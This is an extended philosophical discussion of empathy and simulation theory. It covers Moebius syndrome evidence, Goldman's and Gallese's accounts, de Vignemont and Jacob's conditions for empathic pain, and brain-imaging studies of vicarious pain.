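People born with Moebius syndrome provide a more direct test, since they have never been able to make most facial expressions. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, gave 11 of them five difficult tests of expression recognition and compared each person with 25 healthy young adults. Two of the 11 scored no more than 0.85 standard deviations below the healthy average on every test, the study's threshold for normal performance. These two were no worse at recognizing expressions than at recognizing identities or emotional speech, and they tended to confuse the same expressions as the healthy adults.

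Two people are enough to refute the claim that nobody can recognize expressions efficiently without imitating them. The other nine don't clearly support even the weaker claim that imitation usually helps, because Moebius syndrome often affects vision as well. Reviewers of the paper pointed out that participants who did worse on a visual screening test also did worse with expressions. An earlier study has the same problem. Five of its six participants with the syndrome did badly on at least one expression test, and all five also had trouble with basic vision or with recognizing objects or people's identities. The sixth had none of these problems and scored close to average on expressions.

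Japee's own group found a more selective effect. Their participants with Moebius syndrome needed stronger facial expressions to detect happiness or fear, and they were also poor at perceiving facial movement. But they did well at perceiving body movement, reading emotion from bodies and matching identities, so generally poor eyesight does not explain the result. This is compatible with what Vannuscorps and colleagues found, because someone can score normally on a recognition test and still be a little less sensitive to faint expressions. Together, the studies suggest that moving one's own face may sharpen the perception of other faces, but that people can recognize emotions without it.

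A defender of simulation can add that people with Moebius syndrome may have learned to do the task another way. In *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, an EEG study that Japee reviews, healthy people relied more on areas concerned with movement, while people with facial palsy relied more on lower areas of the temporal lobe. That may be right, but none of this evidence bears much on unmediated resonance, Goldman's preferred model, which requires an emotion but not a mobile face. People with facial paralysis have emotions, even if some describe them as muted, so the patients who matter for that model are still those like NK.

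### Gallese's embodied simulation

Gallese's theory also involves no pretence or deliberate imagining, but it comes from research on movement. Zahavi (2011), in *Empathy and mirroring*, traces it to the discovery of mirror neurons, which respond both when a subject performs an action, such as grasping an object, and when the subject sees another individual perform it. They do not respond to the sight of the object alone or the individual alone. Gallese concludes that we understand an action because our own motor system responds as if we were performing it.

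Gallese extends this to emotions and sensations. When we see someone look disgusted, our brains produce internal representations of the bodily states that go with disgust, and it is "as if" we were disgusted too. He calls this embodied simulation. Unlike the process Goldman usually describes, it is automatic, unconscious and independent of language, and we do not have to identify a feeling in ourselves and then decide to ascribe it to someone else.

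Gallese considers his view a development of Husserl's and Stein's accounts of empathy, and like them he describes our understanding of others as direct. But he also writes that, unless the observer's motor system contributes, an observed movement is "in principle, devoid of meaning for the observer". Phenomenologists deny that we ever start from meaningless movements. Whether he disagrees with them depends on whether he is describing what the observer experiences or what her visual system supplies before her motor system contributes.

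### Whether resonance is simulation

Simulation theorists often introduce their view with a game of chess. To predict your opponent's move, you imagine yourself in his position and decide what you would do. In Zahavi's version, the opponent sweeps the pieces off the board, his face contorted with anger. You don't need to imagine yourself in his position to see that he is angry. Goldman can agree, because he thinks that we read faces by a simpler process than the one we use to predict chess moves. But Zahavi asks why we should call this simpler process simulation, since an automatic response in the brain involves no pretence.

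Goldman answers that only more sophisticated simulation needs pretence. On his general definition, one process simulates another if it duplicates or resembles it in some significant respect. Zahavi finds this too weak, because everything resembles everything else in some respect. Presumably, the significant respect is that observer and target have the same emotion. Goldman sometimes says this, as when he calls the observer's own "disgust experience" the causal basis for ascribing disgust to someone else.

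This version of the theory makes a substantial claim, which Zahavi rejects because, as Husserl argued against Lipps, we can see an attacker's fury without first becoming furious ourselves. Burns (2017), in *Empathy, Simulation, and Neuroscience*, imagines a neighbour who bangs on his door and shouts that the music is too loud. Burns can see that the neighbour is angry while feeling apologetic or unconcerned, and if he does get angry, he is reacting to what he has already seen. Goldman could protect the theory by saying that a flicker of anger came first, too brief for anyone to notice, but the theory would then no longer be about what people can tell they feel.

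Zahavi's other main objection also goes back to the criticism of Lipps. Goldman uses "projection" to mean ascribing a state I am in to another person, and Zahavi argues that this never gets me beyond my own states. Burns gives the example of a student, Eve, who slumps when he hands back her essay and then goes red and stomps out. If he simulates her disappointment and anger, he learns how he feels and has to assume that she feels the same.

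This seems too quick. A thermometer's reading is a state of the thermometer, but we can still learn the room's temperature from it. If seeing a disgusted face reliably makes me feel disgust, my disgust can similarly carry information about yours. Something must link my disgust to your face rather than to the smell of the room. This account would not explain how I got the idea that other people have feelings, but the argument from NK concerns only how we tell one emotion from another.

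Zahavi also objects that to simulate someone accurately, I must set aside any of my beliefs and wishes that she does not share, and he asks how I can do this unless I already know her mind. The chess player can do it because he knows that his opponent is a beginner, so he ignores his own best move before he has any idea what the opponent will play. But he needs some general knowledge about beginners to do this, so his method is not purely simulation.

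### Simulating without noticing it

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher makes a simpler argument from experience. If we always understood other people by consciously simulating them, we should be able to notice ourselves doing it, but when we talk to someone we usually don't. We do sometimes imagine ourselves in another person's position, mostly when their behaviour puzzles us. That we notice it then suggests we aren't doing it the rest of the time.

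Jacob replies that the simulation is not open to introspection. Our brains work out the distance of a chair from the slightly different images in our two eyes without our noticing, so failing to notice a process doesn't show that it isn't happening. The reply works for Gallese's theory and for any version of Goldman's that leaves out felt emotions. It doesn't help someone who claims that we usually understand others by imagining ourselves in their place, because people can normally notice themselves imagining.

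Gallagher and Zahavi also argue that an unnoticed brain process should not count as simulation. For Gallagher, simulating means pretending or using one thing as a model for another, and neurons do neither. Burns similarly holds that imitation is something a person does, as when he shows his son how a circus clown danced. Zahavi adds that an emotion is more than neural activity. If a man neither feels nor shows disgust, activity in his insula does not make him disgusted, so he has no disgust to match his flatmate's.

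This dispute is partly about the word "simulation". Scientists call a computer model of the weather a simulation, although it involves no pretending. But people use the model to learn about the weather, so a simulation theorist should be able to say what uses the simulation in the brain. The natural answer is that later stages of processing use the activity in the insula to classify the face. That answer doesn't depend on pretending, but it is a claim about the brain that could turn out to be false.

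It also allows for a compromise in which the man in the kitchen sees his flatmate's disgust directly, in Zahavi's sense, because his brain simulates it. Simulation would then be part of how he perceives the disgust, just as comparing the images from the two eyes is part of how we see depth, rather than an extra step between perceiving her face and knowing what she feels. Zahavi already allows for subpersonal mechanisms, and Burns argues that the discovery of mirror neurons is compatible with the phenomenological account. Gallese could accept this compromise with little difficulty, but Goldman would have to give up the claim that the man ascribes disgust to her because he experiences it himself.

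The compromise does not settle how the brain recognizes disgust. Zahavi suggests that we might speak of mechanisms that "detect and represent" the other person's emotion. The insula might respond to disgusted faces in this way without putting the observer into anything like disgust. He also points out that paired impairments such as NK's don't show that simulation takes place, because feeling disgust and recognizing it could depend on the same brain region without either depending on the other. This is correct, though simulation theorists at least have an explanation for why the two abilities would share a region.

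The timing of brain responses would help decide between these explanations. Electrodes in the anterior insula of epilepsy patients have picked up responses specific to disgusted faces. If these responses came only after the patients recognized the expression, they would be reactions to it and could not be how the patients recognized it. An early response would fit either simulation or detection. To tell these apart, researchers could stimulate the insula to weaken people's own disgust and see whether recognition suffers to the same degree and at the same sites. The clearest evidence against simulation would be someone who had never been able to feel disgust but recognized it in faces as quickly and accurately as anyone else.

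## An injected child, his sister and his mother: empathy as a shared feeling

Sharing a feeling usually means much more than a flicker of disgust that nobody notices. In *What Is It like to Feel Another's Pain?*, de Vignemont and Jacob (2012) set out to explain a kind of sharing closer to this ordinary idea. They imagine a baby boy who screams as a nurse injects a vaccine into his shoulder. His six-year-old sister watches the needle go in and tenses up, as if her own shoulder were about to hurt. His mother, who is holding him, doesn't imagine a needle in her own body, but his pain is painful to her. The nurse feels sorry for him, and she might do her job less well if she felt any of his pain.

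De Vignemont and Jacob call the boy's own pain, which comes from an injury to his body, standard pain. His sister and mother have vicarious pain, meaning that his pain causes theirs and theirs partly resembles his. The sister's is contagious pain and the mother's is empathetic pain, while the nurse only sympathizes. In much of the paper, de Vignemont and Jacob try to say exactly what the mother has that the sister and the nurse lack.

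### The five conditions

On this account, a person X empathizes with a person Y only if five conditions hold:

1. Affectivity: X is in an affective state, such as a pain or an emotion.
2. Interpersonal similarity: X's state is relevantly similar to Y's.
3. Causal path: Y's state causes X's state.
4. Ascription: X is aware of Y's state.
5. Caring: X cares about Y's affective life.

The affectivity condition rules out standard mindreading, their name for ascribing a feeling to someone without feeling anything oneself. If you get vertigo on a cliff path, I can tell from your behaviour that you are dizzy even though I feel steady. The similarity condition rules out sympathy, since people feel sorry for someone in much the same way whether he is in pain, angry or jealous. The causal condition rules out coincidences. Two passengers on a bumpy flight may be equally frightened, but if the turbulence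 frightens them both, neither is empathizing with the other. The ascription condition rules out contagion. People in a panicking crowd can catch each other's fear without knowing that the others are afraid, let alone what they are afraid of.

As it stands, the ascription condition counts too many cases as empathy. Suppose that Y is anxious and X catches his anxiety without knowing why she feels anxious, and then a third person tells her that Y is anxious. She now feels something similar to what he feels, his anxiety caused hers, and she is aware of his. But it would be odd to say that she empathizes with him, because she acquired her anxiety and her knowledge of his in separate ways. If her psychoanalyst then explains that she caught the anxiety from Y, she understands her own mood better, but she still doesn't empathize with him.

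De Vignemont and Jacob therefore revise the condition to require that X's own state make X aware that Y's state caused it. The feeling has to contribute to the understanding and can't merely occur alongside it.

The sister provides another reason for the revision, though they don't use her this way. A six-year-old watching her brother scream presumably knows that he is in pain. She would meet the original condition, and the other four as well if she is fond of him. The revised condition excludes her because her tense shoulder is not what makes her aware of his pain.

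The table shows which conditions each response meets. A "no" means only that the response can occur without meeting the condition.

| Condition | Standard mindreading | Contagion (the sister) | Sympathy (the nurse) | Empathy (the mother) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affectivity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpersonal similarity | no | yes | no | yes |
| Causal path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ascription, original | yes | no | yes | yes |
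| Ascription, revised | no | no | no | yes |
| Caring | no | no | yes | yes |

This is partly a decision about how to use the word "empathy". De Vignemont and Jacob acknowledge that the psychologist Lauren Wispé defined empathy as an effort to understand another person accurately, which need not involve any feeling. The psychologist Martin Hoffman required a feeling that suits the other person's situation better than one's own, but it didn't have to resemble what the other person feels. De Vignemont and Jacob reply that Hoffman's definition fits what they call sympathy. That is a reasonable way to keep the terms apart, but it gives people who reject the similarity condition no reason to accept it.

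Joel Smith, who built a perceptual account of other minds on Husserl's comparison with the house, raises a more specific objection to the causal condition. In his example, A and B are waiting for an experiment in which they will receive electric shocks. The experimenters lead B into a soundproof room that A can't see into, and A imagines what B is going through and simulates B's pain. It seems natural to say that A empathizes with B, although B's pain cannot affect A.

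Jacob answers in *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences* that if A imagines the shocks in his own body, A's pain is contagious and not empathetic. If B feels no pain, perhaps because he has had an anaesthetic, A has "mis-empathized". And A could judge from what he knows of the experiment that B is in pain, whether or not A feels anything. Jacob may be right about all of this, but he doesn't deal with the case Smith describes, where B really is in pain and A is pained on his behalf. In that case the experiment causes both B's pain and A's feeling, and the causal condition was meant to exclude cases of that kind. It may be enough to require that A's feeling come from his thought of B's pain, which would still exclude the two airline passengers.

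### Running one's pain system off-line

Goldman's distinction between two kinds of imagination helps explain how the mother could feel anything like pain when nothing has injured her. You can suppose that it will rain tomorrow and work out what would follow, without any experience of rain. Or you can visualize the rain, which is a little like seeing it. Goldman calls the second kind enactment-imagination, because you create in yourself a rough copy of the state you are imagining.

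A psychological mechanism runs on-line when it takes its usual input and does its usual job. The visual system, for example, takes signals from the retina and produces a visual experience. According to a well-known theory of mental imagery, we visualize things by running the same system off-line, with input from memory instead of the retina, and this produces an image instead of a perception. De Vignemont and Jacob think that vicarious pain arises in a similar way. The mother's pain system runs without an injury to set it off and produces a feeling that resembles pain.

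Some simulation theorists go further and hold that every mental state, including beliefs and desires, has an imaginary counterpart. De Vignemont and Jacob doubt this, and their account doesn't require it, because it depends only on the case of pain.

An obvious objection is that we can usually imagine things at will, whereas people can't bring on vicarious pain just by deciding to. De Vignemont and Jacob reply that acts do not divide neatly into voluntary and involuntary. The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy called some acts subintentional, such as moving your tongue about in your mouth as you read or tapping your foot to music. You don't intend these movements and may not notice them, but you can stop them once someone points them out, which you can't do with a reflex such as the change in the size of your pupils. De Vignemont and Jacob think that the mother's imagining is like this. Similarly,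 someone suffering along with a character in a film may be able to stop by remembering that it is only a film.

Their main evidence is that vicarious pain varies with what people believe and how they feel about the person in pain. This seems weak, because they also point out that standard pain varies a good deal with circumstances, and standard pain is not something we do, even subintentionally. It also doesn't help their case much that we can stop feeling someone's pain by turning our attention elsewhere. We can get rid of glare by looking away from the lamp, but that doesn't make seeing the glare something we did. The comparison with foot-tapping still shows that vicarious pain could be a form of imagination without being deliberate, which is all they need to answer the objection.

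### Where it hurts and how bad it feels

A toothache has a sensory component, which includes its location and intensity, and an affective component, which is its unpleasantness. The sensory component can occur without the affective one, as in pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people still identify what they feel as pain but don't seem to mind it. De Vignemont and Jacob conclude, partly from experiments with brain scanners and muscle recordings, that vicarious pain can also draw mainly on one component or the other.

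They assign the sensory component of pain to contagion and the affective component to empathy. The sister imagines a sharp pain in her shoulder, at the spot where the needle enters her brother's. She may also find this unpleasant, but only because she expects the needle to hurt. The mother imagines the unpleasantness without imagining the pain in any part of her body.

They also think that the two experiences are about different people. The sister imagines how her own shoulder will feel a moment from now, and what she imagines would be false if no needle came or if an anaesthetic had numbed her. The mother imagines how her son feels at that moment, and what she imagines would be false only if he were not in pain, whichever shoulder the needle went into.

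De Vignemont and Jacob consider whether the mother feels pain at all or is simply distressed. They reply that her feeling is bodily, more like hunger or thirst than like a stubbed toe, since hunger and thirst need not have a definite location. They contrast it with the hurt of being left out of a game, which involves no injury to anyone's body. But this is a difference in what caused the feelings. A mother could be distressed about her son's bodily pain without her distress being any kind of pain, so the contrast doesn't show that her feeling is similar to his in the way the second condition requires.

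Michael and Fardo, in *What (if anything) is shared in pain empathy?*, question how the two components are divided. They know of no evidence that contagious pain is mainly sensory. Contagious fear and contagious sadness are affective and don't seem to involve a particular bodily sensation, so it would be surprising if contagious pain were mainly sensory. They also ask why empathy should leave out the sensory component. If the mother imagines what her son is going through, the sting in his shoulder is as much a part of it as the unpleasantness.

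They mention a study of babies that suggests the same thing. When they saw a person in pain, some eight-month-olds touched the corresponding part of their own bodies. At 16 months, these children were more likely than others to respond helpfully to someone in pain. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that a response like the sister's interferes with attending to someone else, though it could just mean that observant babies grow into helpful toddlers.

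De Vignemont and Jacob do hold something like that. In their view, no experience can be both self-centred and other-directed, so the mother can share her son's pain only if her experience does not concern her own shoulder. If the nurse injected her too, her own pain would probably distract her from his, but only because a person can attend to only so much at once. A driver whose car skids on ice may be afraid for himself and for the child in the back seat, and it would be hard to say which fear he feels at any given moment.

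### Whether sharing or mindreading comes first

The revised ascription condition requires a connection between the mother's feeling and her awareness of her son's pain. De Vignemont and Jacob see two obvious ways to connect them and find problems with both.

If the sharing comes first, the mother feels something like her son's pain and ascribes pain to him as a result. This is Goldman's model of simulation followed by projection. But being in pain is different from believing that someone else is in pain, and it isn't clear why the feeling should lead to the belief. Also, if sharing always led to ascription, contagion wouldn't exist, and the sister would automatically empathize.

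If the mindreading comes first, the mother believes that her son is in pain, and this belief causes her to feel pain for him. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson defined empathy in this way in 1998. De Vignemont and Jacob find it puzzling that a mere belief should produce a painful experience. They also wonder why she would share her son's pain, since pain is a burden and sharing it seems to add nothing to what she already knows. Finally, they cite patients such as NK, because if belief always came first, losing the capacity to feel disgust should not affect the ability to recognize it.

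The objections to putting sharing first are more serious. Beliefs often produce painful feelings, as when someone hears bad news by telephone, and enactment-imagination would explain how the mother's belief does so. Her belief that her son is in pain prompts her to imagine his pain, and imagining it produces the painful feeling through her own pain system. The appeal to NK is also weaker than it looks, because his pattern has been hard to replicate. Even if we accept the pattern, it concerns how people recognize an emotion in the first place, while the claim that mindreading comes first is about what happens after they recognize it.

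It is harder to say why we should take on the burden of the feeling. Jacob returns to this question in 2015 and says we can simply ascribe pain to people we don't care about, whereas we ascribe it empathetically to those we do. That explains when people empathize, but his question was what the feeling contributes to the ascription.

### Unpleasantness without a location

The distinction between the two components is supposed to get de Vignemont and Jacob out of the dilemma. In standard pain, they say, unpleasantness never occurs without at least a rough location in the body. They use this to explain how the mother's feeling could make her aware of its source:

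1. The affective component of her pain system runs off-line, and she feels the unpleasantness of pain.
2. Because unpleasantness normally comes with a location, her pain system expects sensory signs of pain somewhere in her body.
3. No such signs appear.
4. She registers the mismatch and becomes aware that her distress comes from her son's pain and not from an injury of her own.

This doesn't happen to the sister, because the pain she imagines has a definite place in her shoulder. So empathy leads to ascription, unlike contagion, even though both are ways of sharing pain. If the mother failed to register the mismatch, she would think she was in pain herself and start looking for where it hurt.

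A person's own pain may not always have a precise location. *Opioid and Cannabinoid Systems in Pain* describes patients with damage to the somatosensory cortex, the region that maps touch and pain onto the body. They couldn't say where a painful stimulus was or whether it burned or stung, but they had a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that came vaguely from the stimulated limb. De Vignemont and Jacob require only a rough location, so this may be enough. Still, these patients had most of the unpleasantness and little of the sensory detail, and they presumably took the feeling for their own.

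The final step of the mechanism is more doubtful. If the mother notices that she feels bad although no part of her hurts, she can conclude at most that she has no injury, not that someone else has one. Hunger and thirst, to which de Vignemont and Jacob compare her feeling, often have no definite location either, and a man with flu may feel dreadful all over, but nobody concludes that such feelings must belong to someone else.

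Some people feel pain in a particular part of the body and know that it comes from watching somebody else. Grice-Jackson, Critchley and colleagues (2017), in *Consciously Feeling the Pain of Others Reflects Atypical Functional Connectivity*, study the roughly one in four people who report pain when they see another person hurt. In an earlier survey of more than 500 people, they had found two groups of these responders: one felt something sharp, usually in the same place as the injury they were watching, and the other felt something more like nausea, spread over the whole body.

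The first group should resemble the sister, but they told the researchers that the films of injections and sports injuries had triggered their pain. The revised ascription condition requires this sort of awareness. The researchers had asked them in a questionnaire whether a film had triggered any pain, which may have suggested the answer. Even without that question, though, they probably wouldn't have thought that their own arms had been punctured.

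The brain scans don't fit the mechanism well either. Grice-Jackson and colleagues had expected sensory areas to respond mainly in the people who felt pain in a particular place, and affective areas mainly in those who felt general discomfort, but both groups showed activity in both. So the people with general discomfort had sensory activity even though their discomfort had no clear location. Only the people who reported no pain showed affective activity alone, and if they felt nothing unpleasant, they had no feeling whose missing location they could have noticed.

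Other researchers try to explain the difference between one's own pain and another's by a more general capacity. *Vicarious pain is an outcome of atypical body ownership* cites evidence that people who feel vicarious pain have less grey matter in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps direct attention to oneself or to someone else. If this region distinguishes one's own pain from another's, it could do so for both located and unlocated pain. But a difference in grey matter doesn't show how the region would do this, so for now the proposal is less specific than the one it would replace.

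### What the mother already knows

A natural reply to the example of the man with flu is that he is alone in bed, whereas the mother can see her son screaming and will of course connect her distress with him. But if she needs to know that he is in pain to make that connection, then she did not learn of his pain from the missing location.

Michael and Fardo's main objection is that the process begins when the observer perceives or otherwise learns that someone else is in pain, so it is unclear what the final inference adds. They also note that the observer's affective response varies with what she knows about the person in pain, which would be strange if she found out only at the end that another person was involved.

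Jacob seems to concede the point in his own description of empathy. In *Empathy and the Disunity of Vicarious Experiences*, he writes that if I twist my ankle and you empathize with me, "your awareness of my physical pain" causes your vicarious pain. A few pages later, he says that the mismatch leads you to ascribe pain to me. But if you were already aware of my pain, you had already ascribed it to me, unless "awareness" means much less than it seems to.

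One way to break the circle would conflict with what De Vignemont and Jacob say elsewhere. They could say that the needle and the boy's screwed-up face set off his mother's pain system before she has judged anything about him, and that the missing location then turns her reaction into a judgment. People do sometimes react to an injury before they have taken in what happened. But De Vignemont and Jacob argue against the direct-perception account partly because testimony can also cause empathetic pain, and a mother who hears over the telephone that her son is in pain learns of his pain before she feels anything. They also rely on an experiment in which volunteers responded to the sight of a cotton swab on a patient's hand because they had heard that a light touch was painful for such patients. Without that belief, the sight of the swab would not have set off their pain systems.

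The mechanism might still have a more modest use, which is to show the mother that she is not injured. Since she knows about her son, she could then tell where her distress comes from. Read literally, the revised ascription condition requires no more than this. But it was revised because sharing a feeling should contribute to understanding the other person, and here the mother learns something about her own feeling. She may also come to understand better how bad the injection is for him. That would contribute to understanding him, but the missing location does not explain how it happens.

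In *Beyond Empathy for Pain*, De Vignemont and Jacob later took up the demand for a simpler account of how empathy makes us aware of another's emotion, and asked how far their own account extends beyond pain. The mechanism is especially hard to extend. Anxiety and sadness often have no definite bodily location even when they are entirely one's own, so the lack of one can't mark them as someone else's. That lack could not have helped the woman who caught Y's anxiety, whose case was the reason for revising the condition.

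If the mother must already be aware of her son's pain, de Vignemont and Jacob's account begins after the moment Zahavi describes. She might see the pain in his face, as Zahavi holds, and then come to share it by running her own pain system off-line. The two sides would then be using "empathy" for different things, a possibility Dullstein raised. But de Vignemont and Jacob present their view as a rival to the direct-perception account, which they think wrongly treats empathetic pain as a perceptual experience. To be a rival, their view would have to explain how the mother becomes aware of her son's pain, and the mismatch mechanism doesn't explain this.

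### Whether empathy requires caring

De Vignemont and Jacob added the caring condition largely because of brain scans. Affective brain areas respond less strongly to another person's pain in doctors and nurses, in people who think the pain comes from a useful treatment, and in men whom the person in pain has treated unfairly. The two infer that we don't empathize by default with everyone whose pain we notice, and that we have to care about the person first.

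The men presumably cared less about people who had cheated them, but most doctors and nurses care about their patients. Jacob suggests that caring may sometimes require us to override our empathy, as when the pain is a necessary step towards recovery. That is plausible, but it means that a weak response can't by itself show a lack of care. Women showed no such reduction towards unfair people, so either they still cared about them or they empathized without caring, and we can't tell which from the scans. In any case, if caring is necessary for empathy, people who don't care should have no empathy at all, and a weaker response doesn't show that.

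By 2015 Jacob grants that these findings are compatible with the opposite view, that empathy is our default response and something inhibits it in special circumstances. But he finds that view hard to reconcile with the cotton swab experiment, in which volunteers responded to the swab that hurt the patients and not to the needle that didn't. The result seems to fit the view easily enough, since the volunteers responded to what they took to be another person's pain, as they should if empathy is the default. The experiment counts against the idea that the mere sight of a needle sets off empathy, but it has no bearing on whether the volunteers cared about the patients.

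Apart from the scans, de Vignemont and Jacob say only that an egotist's attitude seems hardly compatible with sympathy or empathy. This is clearly right about sympathy, because feeling sorry for someone involves caring about her, but it is less clearly right about empathy. A blackmailer might watch his victim's face, feel an echo of her dread, recognize it as hers and use it to judge how much she will pay. He meets the caring condition if "caring" only means taking an interest in what she feels. If it means wishing her well, he fails the condition, but so far the only reason to deny that he empathizes is that de Vignemont and Jacob have chosen to use the word "empathy" that way.

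## Pain in the scanner: how far the brain evidence shows a shared feeling

De Vignemont and Jacob rely on brain scans both for the caring condition and as their main reason for thinking that the mother's feeling resembles her son's. Tania Singer and her colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. Volunteers in a scanner sometimes received a painful shock and sometimes saw an arrow which meant that their partner was receiving one. A person's own pain involves some brain areas for the sensation and others for its unpleasantness. When their partner was in pain, the volunteers showed activity only in the areas for unpleasantness, mainly the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. People who scored higher on empathy questionnaires showed more of this activity.

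A volunteer's brain responds to her partner's pain somewhat as it does to her own, but it doesn't follow that she feels anything like his pain, or that they are both concerned with the same thing, such as the shock to his hand. A scanner measures brain activity, whereas de Vignemont and Jacob's isomorphism condition requires a similar feeling, so they need some reason to think that similar activity comes with a similar feeling.

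The experiment also can't show how people recognize pain, because it measured how volunteers responded once they knew from the arrow whose pain it was. In 2005 Matthew Botvinick and his colleagues found activity in the same areas when volunteers looked at faces in pain, and a response to a face could in principle help the viewer recognize the pain.

### A needle in someone else's hand

According to *Neural Mechanisms With Respect to Different Paradigms and Relevant Regulatory Factors*, later experiments overturned researchers' early reading of Singer's result, that empathy for pain leaves out the sensory side. The first was by Alessio Avenanti and his colleagues in 2005. Avenanti's team sent magnetic pulses into volunteers' brains to make their hand muscles twitch, and measured the twitches. When the volunteers watched a needle sink deep into the back of a right hand, the twitch in the matching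 muscle of their own right hand became smaller, as if the hand had frozen. Their left hand became more excitable, much as a free hand does when about to pull out something painful. Neither change occurred when they watched a cotton swab stroke the hand or a needle pierce a tomato.

The hand froze more when the volunteers judged the pain to be more intense, but the freezing was unrelated to their scores on empathy questionnaires. In a follow-up experiment, it made no difference whether they simply watched or concentrated on how unpleasant the needle was for the other person. De Vignemont and Jacob conclude that the freezing is a form of contagion, like the sister's tense shoulder. Michael and Fardo reply that the volunteers always knew whose hand it was, so it is unclear why the result should be evidence about contagion.

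The freezing matches the other person's reaction very closely, down to the muscle, but both are bodily reactions. The volunteers could have had it without feeling anything in their hands. It therefore counts towards isomorphism, if at all, only if the condition doesn't require a match in feeling.

Michael and Fardo suggest that Singer and Avenanti got such different results because Singer's volunteers saw an arrow rather than an injured body part, so their brains had nothing to map onto a part of their own bodies. De Vignemont and Jacob accept that such differences may matter, but they point to an experiment in which volunteers watched videos of fingers and feet caught in doors. These volunteers also showed activity only in the areas for unpleasantness, and it made no difference whether they saw a finger or a foot. Other experiments did find sensory activity when volunteers had to attend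 to the intensity or location of the pain. Sensory activity may therefore depend as much on what people attend to as on whether they are empathizing.

In an experiment that Singer's group published in 2006, men's brains responded less to the pain of people who had played unfairly in an earlier game with them. The men presumably knew just as well that these people were in pain, so the strength of the response doesn't reflect what the observer knows. If it reflects how much of the pain the observer shares, then sharing comes in degrees, and the isomorphism condition should include a threshold for how similar the two feelings must be.

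### Loud noises and the "pain matrix"

Neuroscientists often call the brain areas that respond to pain the "pain matrix". Michael and Fardo raise four objections to how de Vignemont and Jacob use it. Three of them, about the final inference and how the two components are divided, came up in the case of the injected boy.

A remaining objection is that the pain matrix may not be specific to pain. Loud sounds, strong but painless vibrations and sudden sights also activate two parts of this network, the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate. These areas may respond to anything that stands out and might be a threat. Timmers, Park and colleagues (2018) report in *Is Empathy for Pain Unique in Its Neural Correlates?* that empathy for states other than pain involves a similar network. Parts of the cingulate that respond to pain respond even in people born unable to feel it.

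This doesn't cast doubt on the overlap itself. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (Fallon, Roberts and Stancak, 2020), a review of 39 experiments with 1,112 participants, describes the same two areas as typically active both in empathy and in felt pain. But the overlap is weak evidence that the two states are alike, because the same brain area can be active in different mental states.

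Michael and Fardo think the scans fit a rival account equally well. The philosophers Peter Goldie and Shaun Gallagher hold that an empathizer engages with the target's experience and comes to have an experience with the same intentional object. If Jim is in pain and Sue takes his perspective, whatever is hurting him comes to stand out for both of them. Both brains then respond to something striking, although Sue need not feel anything like pain. This would satisfy an isomorphism condition about intentional objects but not one about feelings.

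But the scans give little support to the rival account. Someone who has just had several painful shocks will notice an arrow that means "shock", whoever is about to receive it. Her insula may respond to the arrow even if she never considers her partner's point of view. If the activity reflects only how striking the arrow is, it is no better evidence of a shared object than of a shared feeling.

In *Beyond Empathy for Pain*, de Vignemont and Jacob reply to Michael and Fardo and to the philosopher Julien Deonna. They discuss how to interpret findings on vicarious pain if the pain matrix is not specific to pain, and how far the empathizer must share the target's state. They had already said in 2012 that overlap is not identity, so the objection doesn't contradict their account. A defender could stop treating activity in the insula as a sign of pain and still hold that the mother feels something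 like her son's pain. But this would remove the main evidence for the similarity, unless researchers could find brain activity more closely connected to pain.

### Patterns instead of places

A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each of which contains a great many neurons. In the usual analysis, researchers ask whether an area is more active on average during pain than during some comparison task. As with the scans of disgust, an average can hide two different groups of neurons. Pattern analysis tries to avoid this problem by using the differences between voxels. A computer program gives each voxel a weight, *w*, and multiplies it by the activity in that voxel, *a*. Adding up the results gives a score:

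score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + …

The program sets the weights so that the score predicts a measure such as how much pain people report. Researchers then test the score on people whose scans the program has not used. If a pattern that predicts people's own pain also predicts how they respond to the pain of others, the two responses have more in common than a location in the brain.

In 2013, Tor Wager and his colleagues published a pattern of brain activity for physical pain. It predicted pain ratings in a new group of people, including when they had taken an opioid painkiller. It did not predict how much people suffered over a recent romantic break-up, though that distress activated many of the same brain areas.

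Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested whether Wager's pattern also responds to other people's pain. They scanned 28 people who felt three levels of painful heat on an arm or a foot and, in another session, looked at pictures of injured hands and feet. For each picture, the volunteers imagined the injury happening to them and rated how much pain they might feel. The researchers used these ratings to build a second pattern, for observed pain. The table shows how often each pattern's score was higher for the worse of two pains. Guessing would give 50%, and in a group this small neither 32% nor 64% differs reliably from that.

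| Pattern | Stronger or weaker heat on one's own skin | Worse or milder injury in a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wager's pattern for one's own pain | 100% | 32% |
| The pattern for observed pain | 64% | 100% |

The usual analysis of the same scans did find overlapping activity in the anterior insula and the cingulate. But within the overlap, voxels with high weights in one pattern tended to have low weights in the other. The pattern for observed pain relied more on areas people use to think about what others believe and intend. Brain activity also predicted whether the pain was in an upper or a lower limb, with 93% accuracy for both felt and observed pain. This information came from the brain's map of the body for felt pain, as expected, but from elsewhere for observed pain. In a separate group of 15 people, who received electric shocks and simply looked at the pictures, Wager's pattern again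 responded more to felt pain and the second pattern more to observed pain.

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that perceiving someone else's pain does not seem to recruit the same circuits as being in pain. This counts against a version of the isomorphism condition about brain activity. It is less clear whether it counts against a version about feelings, because people can estimate how much a crushed finger would hurt without feeling anything, so the second pattern may reflect estimating pain rather than sharing it. The volunteers in the main experiment also imagined the injuries in their own bodies, which for de Vignemont and Jacob produces contagion. The results are therefore a bigger problem for their account of the sister, whose pain should involve the body map, than for their account of the mother.

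The method can also miss a similarity, because a program built to find the best predictor of a person's own pain need not give weight to what that pain has in common with observed pain. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not be the most sensitive way to find shared activity.

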